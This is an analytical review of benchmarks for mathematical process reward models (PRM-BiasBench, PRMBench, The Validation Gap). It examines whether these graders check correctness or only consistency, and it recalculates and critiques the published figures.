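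Jeff's solution repeats the 3 miles to work, the 3 miles home and the 5 trips a week, so a reader can guess the question and see that 30 is right. A perfect grader might give it 0.97 without the question instead of 1. The solution that leaves out the walk home and answers 3 × 5 = 15 scores 0 with the question, but might score 0.5 without it, because it could be a correct answer to a problem about a one-way trip. (The 0.97 and 0.5 are invented.) Removing the question therefore matters mainly for solutions based on a misreading of it, and even in this example the right solution still scores higher than the wrong one.

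*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence that a response contains information about its prompt. They trained a decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of a prompt from the response alone. In 87.7 per cent of cases, the reconstruction was more accurate from a response that people had preferred than from a version of it rewritten in a different style. Reconstruction accuracy distinguished preferred from rejected responses no better than chance, so a bad answer apparently reveals its prompt about as well as a good one. The test covered helpfulness and safety as well as mathematics, and it doesn't establish that a solution reveals enough of its question for anyone to grade the solution without seeing the question.

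The missing walk home also shows why absolute changes are hard to interpret, since a rise of 0.5 when the question is removed counts the same as a fall of 0.5. PRM-BiasBench reports signed changes, and scores there fell on average for all three question edits.

Replacing the question's numbers with random ones should change the scores of correct solutions. Once Jeff's job is 8 miles away, a solution that uses 3 miles is wrong, and its score should fall to near zero. A solution that was already wrong should stay near zero. A perfect grader's average absolute change would therefore equal the fraction of the 32 solutions that were originally right, ignoring the rare case where an old solution fits the new numbers. That would be 0.9 on an easy collection where nine in ten are right and 0.4 on a hard one where four in ten are. A larger Qwen model from the same family gets 95.7 per cent of GSM8K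 right and 41.2 per cent of OlympiadBench. The smaller model that wrote these solutions presumably also does much better on GSM8K, so the especially large changes there are roughly what a good grader would produce.

Skywork-1.5B departs from this ideal when the questions are shuffled. Pairing Jeff's solution with a question about a rope makes it just as wrong as pairing it with a question with random numbers, so the two edits should change the scores equally, but shuffling changed them less. Low starting scores can't explain the difference if, as the design suggests, both edits were applied to the same solutions.

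The consistency explanation doesn't predict this order either, because an unrelated question is less consistent with the solution than the original question with random numbers. The possible explanation for Qwen's scores, that the model reacts to contradictions of particular lines in the solution, fits better. Random numbers in the question contradict several lines, an unrelated question contradicts fewer, and a missing question contradicts none. The three effects follow the same order, although nobody counted the contradictions.

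Training may explain why an unrelated question has so little effect. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* that reward models generalise poorly because developers train them to widen the gap between preferred and rejected responses while overlooking the prompt. The models here learn from right-or-wrong labels instead of preferences, but the usual training data still pairs each solution with its own question, so a model isn't trained to reject a good solution to a different problem.

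### Which solution gets picked

For the best-of-N tests, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model generated the candidates for the Skywork PRMs, and Llama-3.2-1B, a much weaker model, generated those for the two Llama reward models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over MATH500, GSM8K, OlympiadBench and Minerva Math.

| Input to the reward model | Skywork-1.5B, N = 16 | Skywork-7B, N = 16 | Llama ORM, N = 8 | Llama PRM, N = 8 |
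|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection (one answer) | 64.4 | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Question and full solution | 66.5 | 67.4 | 35.2 | 33.0 |
| Question removed | 66.1 | 67.2 | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| Question shuffled | 65.4 | 64.5 | 24.0 | 23.2 |
| First half of steps cut | 65.5 | 66.4 | 32.2 | 30.8 |
| Last half of steps cut | 64.6 | 65.5 | 32.6 | 29.7 |

Two of the paper's averages for Skywork-7B don't match the scores in their rows, so the table gives recalculated values. The average is 64.5 instead of 64.7 with a shuffled question, and 65.5 instead of 64.5 without the last steps. Xu and colleagues write that shuffling the question lowered scores the most for both Skywork models. At N = 16 this is true of Skywork-7B, but Skywork-1.5B's score fell more when the last half of the solution was missing.

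They describe the loss from removing the question as minor, and for Skywork-1.5B it is only 0.4 points. But selection had added just 2.1 points, so leaving out the question removed almost a fifth of the benefit. The Llama PRM lost 1.9 points of its 8.2-point gain, and the ORM lost 3.0 of about 10. Most of the benefit remains in all these cases, which fits the idea that solutions contain much of the information in their questions, but including the question clearly helps.

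The Skywork results are also too noisy to support firm conclusions. On MATH500, Skywork-1.5B picked more right answers without the question than with it at every N tested, by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points. Removing the question is unlikely to help a reward model, so differences of this size are probably due to chance. Minerva Math has only 272 problems, so the drop from 38.6 to 37.1 per cent at N = 16 is a difference of four problems.

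Changing or removing the question could have a larger effect on the Llama models' results. On GSM8K, the generator got 54.0 per cent right with a single answer, and selection by the ORM raised this to 74.7 per cent. Accuracy with selection fell to 68.6 per cent without the question and to 53.8 per cent with a shuffled question, which eliminated the benefit of selection.

Xu and colleagues take this collapse as more evidence that reward models prioritise consistency, but a perfect grader would show the same collapse. With the wrong question in place, every candidate is wrong, so all eight should score zero and the choice between them would be random. It would be more worrying if selection still worked well. Skywork-1.5B did stay a point above the single answer, which suggests that some of its preference for right solutions doesn't depend on the question.

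With a shuffled question, the Llama PRM scored 23.2, below the single answer's 24.8. This doesn't necessarily mean that it preferred bad solutions. Xu and colleagues sampled the candidates with some randomness (a temperature of 0.8), but they don't say how they produced the single answers. If those were the generator's most likely outputs, they could easily be better than a random pick from the candidates. They also don't say whether they paired all the candidates for a problem with the same wrong question. If they used a different one for each, the winner would depend partly on which candidate's question happened to fit it best.

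Xu and colleagues did not run best-of-N with random numbers in the question, although this edit changed the scores most. Repeating best-of-N with the same candidates would have the same problem as shuffling, because none of them would answer the new question. A more informative test would mix solutions to the old numbers with solutions to the new ones, then count how often the reward model picks a solution that fits the new question.

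### When scores shift together

The two kinds of result don't have to agree, because best-of-N only compares answers to the same question. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, point out that adding a constant to every score for one prompt leaves the choice between its answers unchanged. If removing Jeff's question lowered all sixteen candidates' scores by 0.2, the same candidate would still score highest. Xu and colleagues used rank correlation to check the order of the candidates directly on MATH500 and OlympiadBench, and found that the order changed least when the question was missing.

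A shift like this does matter to a developer who pools solutions to many problems and keeps the highest-scoring ones as training data. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested general chat reward models for this use, checking whether prompts whose answers people rated as more helpful also got higher average scores from the models. The correlations were between 0.40 and 0.58 with the original prompts, but fell to between −0.03 and 0.15 when a fixed instruction replaced every prompt. It is not known whether mathematical PRMs behave the same way, but a PRM's ability to select good solutions without the question doesn't justify leaving the question out when comparing solutions to different problems.

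### How far the consistency explanation reaches

PRM-BiasBench partly replicates this result, since changing numbers also caused the largest average score drops for both of its PRMs. It has no best-of-N test, so the selection results come only from the four reward models that Xu and colleagues chose. Two of these do poorly at finding errors on ProcessBench, the collection in which experts marked the first errors. *Stop Summation* (2025) reports F1 scores of 26.6 out of 100 for the RLHFlow PRM and 42.1 for Skywork-7B, against 56.5 for a Qwen model trained on OpenAI's human labels. These scores combine how often a model locates the first error with how often it passes a correct solution. Stronger PRMs might make more use of the question.

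A larger problem is that none of the six edits separates consistency from correctness. Changing the question makes the solution both inconsistent with it and wrong, so a model that checked either property should lower its score. Cutting the steps removes evidence useful to any grader, and a success-probability PRM's estimate should be less certain halfway through a solution than at the end. To separate the two properties, a test needs solutions that agree with the question and contain no internal contradiction but are still wrong, like the one that multiplies Jeff's 3 miles by 5 trips and leaves out his walk home. Ordinary best-of-N probably includes some such candidates, and all four reward models beat the single answer there, so their scores track correctness to some degree. But Xu and colleagues didn't sort the wrong candidates by type, and a model could get the same gains by rejecting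 only those with visible contradictions.

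## PRMBench: false statements and contradictions written into the steps

One way to test a PRM is to write something false into a step and check whether the PRM rejects that step. This is more direct than editing the question, which leaves the solution unchanged, or inserting an assumption, which can be harmless. *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) contains 6,216 such cases with 83,456 labelled steps. The PRM judges each step individually, so the results don't depend on the rule for combining step scores, which complicated the comparison of Qwen and Skywork in PRM-BiasBench.

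### From a correct solution to a flawed one

Song and colleagues took solutions from PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues' collection of human-labelled steps, and kept only those with no wrong steps. They gave GPT-4o a problem, its answer and its solution, described one type of error, and asked for a version that looked plausible but was wrong. GPT-4o could alter steps, add steps or change the question. It also had to list the steps that were now wrong, and the benchmark's labels come from these lists. An automatic filter removed outputs with the wrong structure.

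PRMBench has nine classes, and six of them concern false or missing content:

- Empirical soundness: a step contradicts established facts, for example by bringing in a false assumption.
- Step consistency: a step contradicts another step.
- Domain consistency: a step uses a rule that holds elsewhere but not here.
- Confidence invariance: a step makes a false claim with unwarranted certainty.
- Prerequisite sensitivity: the reasoning leaves out a condition that it needs.
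- Deception resistance: a step looks right but contains a subtle falsehood. In the printed example, a proof applies the mean value theorem to a function whose values are vectors, where the theorem fails.

Two more classes cover redundant steps and circular reasoning. The last class contains 165 correct solutions written by Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ, and a good grader should approve every step. The other eight classes have about 750 cases each. The average solution has 13.4 steps, of which 2.1 are wrong.

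An example for empirical soundness starts from a problem about exchange rates. A scoop of gelato costs 1,200 lire in Italy and $1.50 in the United States, and the question is how many dollars 1,000,000 lire are worth. The correct solution divides 1.50 by 1,200 to get 0.00125 and multiplies by 1,000,000 to get 1,250. The altered solution also reaches 1,250 in step 5, but then continues:

- Step 6: Transaction fees add another 10 per cent.
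- Step 7: x = 1250 + 0.10 × 1250.
- Step 8: x = 1375.
- Step 9: So 1,000,000 lire are worth $1,375.

The question mentions no fees. Unlike the assumption about a and b in PRM-BiasBench, the assumption about fees changes the answer, so both types of PRM should penalise it. A step-correctness PRM should reject step 6, and a success-probability PRM's score should fall to zero by step 9.

### Why the benchmark does not use plain accuracy

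PRMBench judges each step correct or wrong by comparing the PRM's score with a threshold specified for that model. The percentage of right verdicts is a poor summary of performance because, on average, only 2.1 of 13.4 steps are wrong, so a model that approved everything would be right on 84.3 per cent of steps. GPT-4o, acting as a grader, is right on 79.0 per cent, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (Qwen-7B below) on only 85.1 per cent.

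Song and colleagues therefore use PRMScore, which combines two F1 scores:

PRMScore = w₁ × F1(wrong steps) + w₂ × F1(correct steps)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For wrong steps, precision is the share of rejected steps that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong steps that the model rejects. *MedPRMBench* (2026), a medical counterpart to PRMBench, gives the F1 scores for wrong and correct steps a weight of ½ each, and these weights reproduce the published scores. For example, Qwen-7B has an F1 of 39.4 on wrong steps and 91.5 on correct ones, which average to 65.5.

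A model that approves every step has an F1 of 0 on wrong steps and about 91.5 on correct ones, so its PRMScore is about 46. Other scores should be compared with that baseline rather than with 0. A PRMScore of 65, for example, is only a little over a third of the way from 46 to 100.

Song and colleagues report that some models score below random guessing, which they put at a PRMScore of 50.0. They also list random guessing as right on half of the correct steps and half of the wrong ones, but a guesser with those accuracies would score only about 43. To reach 50, a guesser would have to reject about 16 per cent of steps, the true share of wrong ones. Math-Shepherd scores 47.0, which is better than the first kind of guessing and worse than the second.

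### Scores by class

The table gives the PRMScores for the six classes. The last column is calculated from the average numbers of correct and wrong steps in each class.

| Class | Math-Shepherd | Skywork-7B | Qwen-7B | Qwen-72B | Humans | Approving everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical soundness | 49.4 | 69.4 | 71.8 | 73.7 | 84.8 | 44 |
| Step consistency | 44.5 | 67.1 | 67.3 | 71.1 | 85.0 | 47 |
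| Domain consistency | 41.3 | 67.7 | 66.3 | 72.2 | 81.3 | 46 |
| Confidence invariance | 47.7 | 69.9 | 78.5 | 78.6 | 86.1 | 47 |
| Prerequisite sensitivity | 47.2 | 60.9 | 57.6 | 60.3 | 81.6 | 45 |
| Deception resistance | 48.6 | 65.8 | 69.1 | 71.2 | 82.1 | 45 |
| All nine classes | 47.0 | 65.1 | 65.5 | 68.2 | 83.8 | 46 |

Skywork-7B and Qwen-7B are close in most PRMBench classes, although in PRM-BiasBench an inserted assumption lowered Qwen's score by 0.78 and Skywork's by only 0.15. On contradictions between steps, Skywork rejects 56.6 per cent of the wrong steps and Qwen 37.6 per cent, but Skywork also rejects more of the correct ones (12.3 against 5.6 per cent). If Skywork were much less sensitive to false content, it should trail far behind Qwen in PRMBench. Much of the gap in PRM-BiasBench therefore probably comes from harmless assumptions, starting scores and the different rules for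 combining step scores.

Song and colleagues print two sets of results for Skywork-7B. In their main results it scores 65.1, approving 88.5 per cent of correct steps and rejecting 42.7 per cent of wrong ones. In their table on bias it scores 36.2, approving 30.1 per cent of correct steps and rejecting 79.7 per cent of wrong ones. The detailed results for empirical soundness, prerequisite sensitivity and deception resistance also match the lower set. A stricter threshold in one of the runs would explain the difference, since it would reject more steps of both kinds. If so, the choice of threshold alone can move a PRM from near the top of the open models to below the score it would get by approving every step.

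The human scores are only a rough point of comparison. Three volunteers with bachelor's degrees or equivalent split the classes, taking three each and grading 50 cases per class, so each class score comes from one person.

### Which wrong steps the PRMs catch

PRMBench counts every step that GPT-4o listed as wrong, which in a case like the gelato problem may include steps that merely follow from the invented fee. The detailed results also give each model's accuracy on the first wrong step alone. The differences between the two measures are consistent with how the models were trained.

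| Share rejected, per cent | Math-Shepherd: first wrong step | Math-Shepherd: all wrong steps | Qwen-7B: first wrong step | Qwen-7B: all wrong steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical soundness | 58.0 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 43.3 |
| Step consistency | 63.0 | 68.6 | 43.8 | 37.6 |
| Domain consistency | 52.2 | 60.5 | 42.0 | 39.1 |
| Confidence invariance | 72.2 | 75.1 | 70.4 | 60.5 |
| Prerequisite sensitivity | 45.0 | 54.5 | 17.7 | 18.1 |
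| Deception resistance | 57.1 | 62.8 | 46.9 | 37.3 |

In every class, Math-Shepherd rejects a larger share of all wrong steps than of first wrong steps, while Qwen-7B shows the reverse in five of the six. Given an average of 2.8 wrong steps per case in empirical soundness, the figures imply that Qwen-7B rejects 56 per cent of first wrong steps there but only about 36 per cent of later ones, and that Math-Shepherd rejects about 74 per cent of later ones.

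This is roughly what their training targets predict. Math-Shepherd learned to estimate success, and once a solution has gone wrong, its chances stay poor at every later step. Qwen-7B learned to judge the current step, and 1250 + 125 = 1375 is correct arithmetic. Some of Qwen's misses may therefore be disagreements about the label. (Errors recomputed through all the later steps need a test of their own.)

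Qwen's result on PRMBench is also much closer to its PRM-BiasBench result than a catch rate of 43 per cent suggests, though the two don't agree exactly. In PRM-BiasBench, a single rejected step was enough to lower Qwen's trajectory score, and between 68 and 88 per cent of the solutions with an inserted assumption lost more than half a point. In PRMBench, Qwen-7B rejects the first wrong step in 56 per cent of the empirical soundness cases. Rejecting any later wrong step would also count, so it would mark down at least 56 per cent of these solutions.

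### The bias towards approval

Most of the PRMs approve too many wrong steps. ReasonEval-7B, an open PRM, correctly classifies 95.5 per cent of correct steps but only 21.2 per cent of wrong ones. For a PRM from the RLHFlow project, the figures are 95.0 and 13.0 per cent. General language models used as graders are more balanced. GPT-4o scores 82.9 and 58.2 per cent, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scores 89.0 and 49.8 per cent.

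Math-Shepherd rejects 61.1 per cent of wrong steps, twice Qwen-7B's share, but also 48.5 per cent of correct ones. Its low PRMScore therefore comes from a failure to distinguish correct steps from wrong ones, not from leniency, which makes it the exception among the models in the tables above.

Agrawal reports that Qwen-7B approves 69.3 per cent of wrong steps on PRMBench. That figure includes redundant and circular steps, many of which contain nothing false. Qwen-7B rejects only 3.5 per cent of the redundant ones, which is reasonable for a model trained to judge correctness. When both classes are left out and the other six are weighted by their numbers of wrong steps, Qwen-7B's approval rate falls to about 62 per cent, and Qwen-72B's falls from 61 per cent to about 52. The bias remains, but it is somewhat smaller than the overall figures suggest.

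PRM800K has the label imbalance that Agrawal blames for this bias, with 73.1 per cent of its steps correct but only 14.2 per cent of its solutions correct throughout. Training Qwen-7B further on pairs of continuations of the same partial solution, one correct and one wrong, lowered the share of wrong steps it accepted from 69.3 to 47.1 per cent, but raised the share of correct steps it rejected from 4.3 to 12.7 per cent. PRMScore rose by only 2.5 points, to 68.0.

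Whether that trade is worth making depends on how developers use the scores. Agrawal analyses best-of-N with a grader that only approves or rejects whole solutions. If a fraction p of the candidates is right and the grader approves every right solution and a fraction α of the wrong ones, then as N grows the chance of picking a right answer approaches

p / (p + (1 − p)α)

With p = 0.5 and α = 0.4, the ceiling is 71 per cent, however many candidates there are. A grader that never approves a wrong solution has no such ceiling, even if it rejects many right ones, because with enough candidates it will eventually approve a right one. Agrawal concludes that wrongly rejecting steps mainly slows the search. But the theorem treats the two errors separately, and real graders make both. When a grader approves some wrong solutions, rejecting right ones also lowers the ceiling. If the grader in the example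 rejects 30 per cent of the right solutions, the ceiling drops to 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.20), or 64 per cent.

Song and colleagues also measure bias by the similarity between a model's results on the original solutions and on the altered ones. ReasonEval-7B scores 91.6 and the RLHFlow PRM 95.0, compared with 79.4 for random guessing. They interpret these scores as a sign that the models struggle to tell good steps from bad. But their formula compares accuracies, so a perfect grader would also score 100. The separate accuracies on correct and wrong steps are better evidence.

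Song and colleagues also compared PRMScore with best-of-8 selection on MATH and OlympiadBench and found almost no relation between the two. Math-Shepherd, with a PRMScore of 47.0, picked a right answer 74.3 per cent of the time, while Qwen-7B, with a PRMScore of 65.5, did so 73.4 per cent of the time. Across seven PRMs, the rank correlation was −0.05. Song and colleagues see this as a sign that PRMs which select well can still miss wrong steps. That is true of individual models, but all seven PRMs picked right answers between 72.7 and 75.1 per cent of the time, so chance may explain much of their ranking. With thirteen PRMs and four problem collections, the correlation was 0.28. Selection also depends only on the order of the scores, so a PRM that rejects half of all correct steps can still select well.

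### Early and late errors

Song and colleagues found that the dedicated PRMs Math-Shepherd and ReasonEval-7B were gradually better at detecting errors the later they appeared in a solution, while proprietary models such as GPT-4o performed about the same at every position. Wrong steps are most common at step 5 and become rarer after that, so the results for late positions rest on fewer cases.

The effect of an error's position is hard to separate from the effect of its type. In the confidence invariance category, the first wrong step comes on average at step 11.4 of 14.2, and Qwen-7B rejects 60.5 per cent of the wrong steps. In prerequisite sensitivity, where the solution leaves out necessary conditions, the first wrong step comes at step 6.2 of 12.7, and Qwen-7B rejects 18.1 per cent. The lower rate may be due to the earlier position or to the type of error.

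The printed example for confidence invariance, which reuses the gelato problem, suggests why late errors could be easier to detect. The solution gives the correct value, 1,250, in step 5 and calls it final in step 6, then changes it to 12,500 in step 7 after "a closer look". A PRM can catch this by comparing two lines, whereas an error in step 2 has much less earlier text to contradict. Math-Shepherd's training target offers another explanation, because the chance of success becomes clearer near the end of a solution.

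### Does GPT-4o make realistic mistakes?

Some of the altered steps contain wording that reveals the error. In the printed example for step consistency, an earlier line establishes that x² = x + 1, and the altered step begins with "Incorrectly substitute". A solver trying to get the answer right would not write that, and a PRM could reject the step because of the word "Incorrectly" alone. Agrawal makes the general point that artificial alterations can leave superficial traces for a model to exploit. If such traces are common, PRMBench overstates how well PRMs detect errors. *ProcessBench* avoids this problem because its errors were not deliberately inserted.

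The labels can also make a PRM look worse than it is. Song and colleagues print a case in which the problem asks for a product of cosines, and the solution has correctly turned it into a product of squared sines. GPT-4o inserted a detour through the formula for a sum of sines and labelled steps 8 to 15 as wrong:

- Step 8 proposes to use the formula, which is a bad plan for a product.
- Step 9 states the formula, and it is a true identity.
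- Steps 10 and 11 apply it correctly.
- Step 12 gets the value wrong, as if the formula did not halve the angles, and step 13 repeats the wrong value.
- Step 14 remarks, correctly, that none of this helps with the product.
- Step 15 gives the answer as 1/8, which is right.

Only steps 12 and 13 contain false mathematics. GPT-4o's explanation places the fault in steps 8 to 13, which doesn't match its own labels. The Gemini model approved steps 9, 11, 12, 13 and 14. It was rightly penalised for approving steps 12 and 13, but it was also penalised for approving the other three, which are true. We can't tell from one case how common such labels are, though Song and colleagues present this one as representative.

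The human check would not necessarily have caught the five debatable labels in the sine case. Five volunteers reviewed 10 per cent of the cases. They judged over 92 per cent of the alterations they reviewed to be reasonable, meaning that the solution could plausibly occur, was definitely wrong and contained an error that fitted its class. They also judged that over 98 per cent of the altered solutions really differed from the originals. The volunteers were not asked to confirm the label of each step, although PRMScore is calculated from those labels.

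If the unchecked cases are as good as the checked ones, a volunteer would have rejected the alteration in up to about 450 of them. The check provides some evidence of realism, since the first question covered plausibility. But that question combined plausibility with two other conditions in a single yes or no answer, and agreeing that a solution could happen is easier than saying how often a model would produce it.

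Some PRMs were trained on the original solutions, which could also bias their scores. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) therefore excludes every model trained on PRM800K from its PRMBench comparison. The direction of the effect is unclear. A PRM that has memorised a solution as correct might accept the unchanged steps more reliably, but it might also accept the changed ones too readily. A Qwen PRM trained on PRM800K scores 58.3, below Qwen-7B's 65.5, so training on the originals evidently does not guarantee a high score.

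### Results from 2026

*GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports PRMScores of 74.6 for a PRM with 14 billion parameters and 73.9 for a version with 4 billion, against 68.2 for Qwen-72B in the original study. On empirical soundness, the 14-billion-parameter model scores 80.3, not far below the human score of 84.8.

Unlike the PRMs above, the model writes an analysis of each step before giving its verdict, and it reads the whole solution, including the later steps and its own verdicts on the earlier ones. When it was given the later steps, it picked the wrong step as the first error in 15.7 per cent of cases, down from 37.6 per cent. However, it can't score a partial solution until something has completed it, so searching among partial solutions takes more computation.

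Its training also resembles the test. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues first trained it on correct solutions with deliberately inserted errors, then on difficult cases from PRM800K. The 4-billion-parameter version already scored 72.9 after the first stage. The gain over older PRMs may therefore partly reflect practice on this kind of error.

Scores from different papers also need to be compared with caution. GenPRM-7B, another PRM that writes out its reasoning, scores 67.4 in Zhang, Jiao and colleagues' paper and 50.5 in Agrawal's. In Agrawal's test, it rejects 73.9 per cent of wrong steps but also nearly half of the correct ones, so the two papers probably ran the model differently or used different thresholds. The 17-point difference is larger than the gap between Skywork-7B and the new 14-billion-parameter model.

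Training labels still make a large difference. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) reports that a PRM trained on its labels scored 21.87 per cent higher on PRMBench, in relative terms, than one trained on Monte Carlo labels. The gains were largest in the soundness classes, which cover false statements and contradictions.

The closest comparison for newer general language models is *MedPRMBench*, a medical benchmark that uses the same formula. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 75.4 on it, GPT-5.2 scored 74.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 73.7. A dedicated medical PRM caught 83.8 per cent of the wrong steps but raised so many false alarms that it scored only 56.1, much like Math-Shepherd in mathematics. These scores can't be ranked against the mathematical ones, because the problems and the altered steps differ.

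In mathematics, the 14-billion-parameter model is within nine points of the human score in five of the six classes. The exception is prerequisite sensitivity, where it scores 65.9 and the human grader 81.6. In the printed example for that class, the problem is to find every x such that (√(x − 3))² = 5. The solution rewrites this as |x − 3| = 5 and answers 8 and −2, but √(x − 3) is not real when x = −2. The algebra after the first step is correct, so to reject the answer a PRM has to apply the condition x ≥ 3, which the solution never mentions.

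## A wrong result carried consistently through the rest of the solution

When a solver makes a slip and then reasons correctly from it, every later line is consistent with the slip. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) describes a solution that gives 29 as the remainder when 1,024 is divided by 33. The correct remainder is 1, since 33 × 31 = 1,023. The solution gets three more remainders wrong, uses the wrong values in later products and ends with an answer that matches its working, so checking it for contradictions reveals none. A second solution contains a faulty inference that no later step uses, and its final answer contradicts results that earlier steps correctly established, so comparing the answer with those steps reveals an error.

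Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs*, call the original slip a native error. They call a later step an accumulation error if it is valid in itself but rests on a wrong earlier step. In Jeff's carried-through solution, 3 + 3 = 7 is the native error and 7 × 5 = 35 is the accumulation error. They complain that earlier work, including that of Lightman and colleagues, handled such steps only by discarding everything after the first mistake.

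### A second chance to notice

Because a PRM scores each step without seeing the later ones, it gives the isolated and carried-through errors in the Jeff example the same score at step 1. Only the isolated error gives the PRM a second chance to detect a mistake, at step 2, where 6 contradicts 7.

Suppose, using invented rates, that a step-correctness PRM rejects the wrong step half the time. When it misses that step, it rejects the next step 40 per cent of the time if the next step contradicts the wrong one, and 10 per cent of the time if it agrees. Under the minimum rule, the PRM marks down 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 70 per cent of isolated errors and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 55 per cent of carried-through ones. The gap shrinks as the PRM catches more of the wrong steps, and disappears if it catches them all.

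For an ideal success-probability PRM with the last-step rule, a carried-through error is easier to catch than one that is not carried through, because only the carried-through error spoils the answer. The idea that carried-through errors are harder to catch therefore applies mainly to step-correctness PRMs and to graders that read a whole solution before giving a verdict. Agreement between the lines might even make a whole-solution grader more likely to accept the error.

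*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides some indirect evidence. In this study, 14 open language models and GPT-4o solved problems and judged each other's solutions, writing out their reasoning before each verdict. The judges rejected fewer of the wrong solutions when a stronger model had written them. This may be because stronger models work more consistently from their own mistakes, or because their mistakes are subtler. Separating the two explanations would require comparing solutions that contain the same mistake, with the wrong result carried through consistently in one version and not in the other.

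### The same sum, wrong in one place or in two

Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, ran this comparison on a very small scale. Their problems need a single addition of two one-digit numbers with a two-digit sum, and each solution states the result twice, in an equation and in a closing sentence. The correct version might run "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." There are three wrong versions:

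- Error in the equation: 5 + 8 = 16, and Jane has 13 apples.
- Error in the answer: 5 + 8 = 13, and Jane has 16 apples.
- Same error in both: 5 + 8 = 16, and Jane has 16 apples.

Four language models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters classified the reasoning as valid or invalid, across eight phrasings of the problem. A model got credit for a pair only if it rejected the wrong version and accepted the correct one. The table gives the percentage of pairs each model got right.

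| Place of the error | Qwen2.5-1.5B, general | Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | Llama-3.2-3B | Phi-3-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equation only | 60.5 | 99.0 | 87.7 | 89.5 |
| Answer only | 59.0 | 98.5 | 86.4 | 89.4 |
| Both | 12.4 | 3.4 | 12.3 | 41.0 |

Random guessing would get 25 per cent of the pairs right, and approving everything would get none. Three of the four models fall below random guessing when the error is in both places. The specialised mathematics model does worst, although it is nearly perfect on isolated errors. The first and third rows contain the same false equation, 5 + 8 = 16, so any model that redid the sum would catch it in both.

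The first two rows are almost identical, although the answer is right in one and wrong in the other. Apparently the models respond to a disagreement between the two numbers, largely regardless of which one is wrong. That suits their task, which was to judge whether the reasoning contained a mistake, but it would be a poor way to estimate whether the final answer is right.

### Where the models compare and where they calculate

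Bertolazzi and colleagues then looked for the parts of each network that produce the verdict. A language model processes text in layers, each containing attention heads, which let one position in the text draw on information from others. They estimated how strongly each internal connection affected the choice between words like "valid" and "invalid". Fewer than 0.1 per cent of the connections were enough to reproduce the models' behaviour.

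The components involved included what Bertolazzi and colleagues call consistency heads, which are in the lower to middle layers. In the general Qwen model, one such head links the digits of the equation's result to those of the final answer when they match. It behaves much the same when both numbers are 16 as when both are 13.

To test whether these heads matter, the team ran the models on solutions with the error in both places, but replaced the heads' attention patterns with patterns recorded when only the equation was wrong. Replacing the patterns in two to six heads improved detection in all four models. For comparison, the team also patched the same number of randomly chosen heads. Because the team multiplied the replacement patterns by 3.1 to 3.4, the experiment shows that the heads can change the verdict when amplified this much, but it is weaker evidence of how much they normally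 contribute.

All four models gave the correct result every time they were asked to complete the equation. But when the researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to read the correct sum from the models' internal states, the probes mostly succeeded only in the upper layers. The comparison happens in lower layers, before the correct sum is fully available.

Based on this explanation, the team tried a second intervention in the general Qwen model. They took the internal state from layer 22 at the first digit of the stated result, where the model is about to predict the second digit, and added it to layer 1 at the second digit. Accuracy on errors in both places rose by about 81 per cent, which must mean percentage points, since accuracy started at only 12 per cent and the team describes the gap as effectively closed. Accuracy on isolated errors barely fell. Llama-3.2-3B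 gained less from a similar change.

Phi-3-Mini, which did best on errors in both places, already has some information about the correct sum in its middle layers, as the explanation predicts. In the text, it is the only such model, but a figure caption also lists the mathematical Qwen model, which did worst. If the caption is right, having the sum available early isn't enough, and the model must also use it for the verdict.

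In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) present evidence that the network contains the missing knowledge. They could read the correct answer to three-digit additions from a model's internal states even when the model wrote a wrong one. Detectors built on these states predicted with over 90 per cent accuracy whether the model's output was correct, and probes trained on plain additions also worked well on school word problems that need only addition. These detectors use the internal states of the model doing the calculation, whereas a PRM scores a calculation that another model has already written.

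### How much of this applies to PRMs

The two PRMs in PRM-BiasBench share a base model, which is a larger relative of the mathematics model that got 3.4 per cent. A PRM could well inherit the tendency to compare numbers instead of recalculating them. It would then react strongly to a question with changed numbers, as both PRMs did, and more weakly to a wrong sum that is used consistently in the rest of the solution.

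The inference is uncertain because the PRMs differ from the small models in three ways. They are trained further on labelled steps, many of which contain plain calculation errors, and this training may teach them to check sums. They are also larger. Finally, the small models gave one verdict after reading everything, while a PRM has to score 5 + 8 = 16 before any second 16 appears. Bertolazzi and colleagues didn't test the equation by itself, so their results don't show what a model does when it has nothing to compare the sum with. They also caution that their findings might not extend to other operations, harder problems or larger models.

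*Socratic-PRMBench* (2025), a benchmark organised by types of reasoning, found that the error positions reported by Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and by o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, were markedly later overall than the true positions. These models may miss the original error and flag later steps that it affects. But the comparison is between two overall distributions of positions, so a model that missed most early errors and caught most late ones would produce the same shift, even if it flagged every error it caught at the right step.

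A high catch rate also wouldn't show that a model can tell carried-through errors from correct work. On the same benchmark, Skywork-7B rejected 93.0 per cent of wrong steps but accepted only 22.7 per cent of correct ones. A model this strict will mark down nearly every solution, whether or not it contains a carried-through error.

Some designs separate the two kinds of check. The PRM in *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) first predicts whether a step contains a mathematical error and whether it conflicts with the question or earlier steps, then uses both predictions to score the step. For Jeff's carried-through error, the PRM would need to flag only the mathematical error at step 1.

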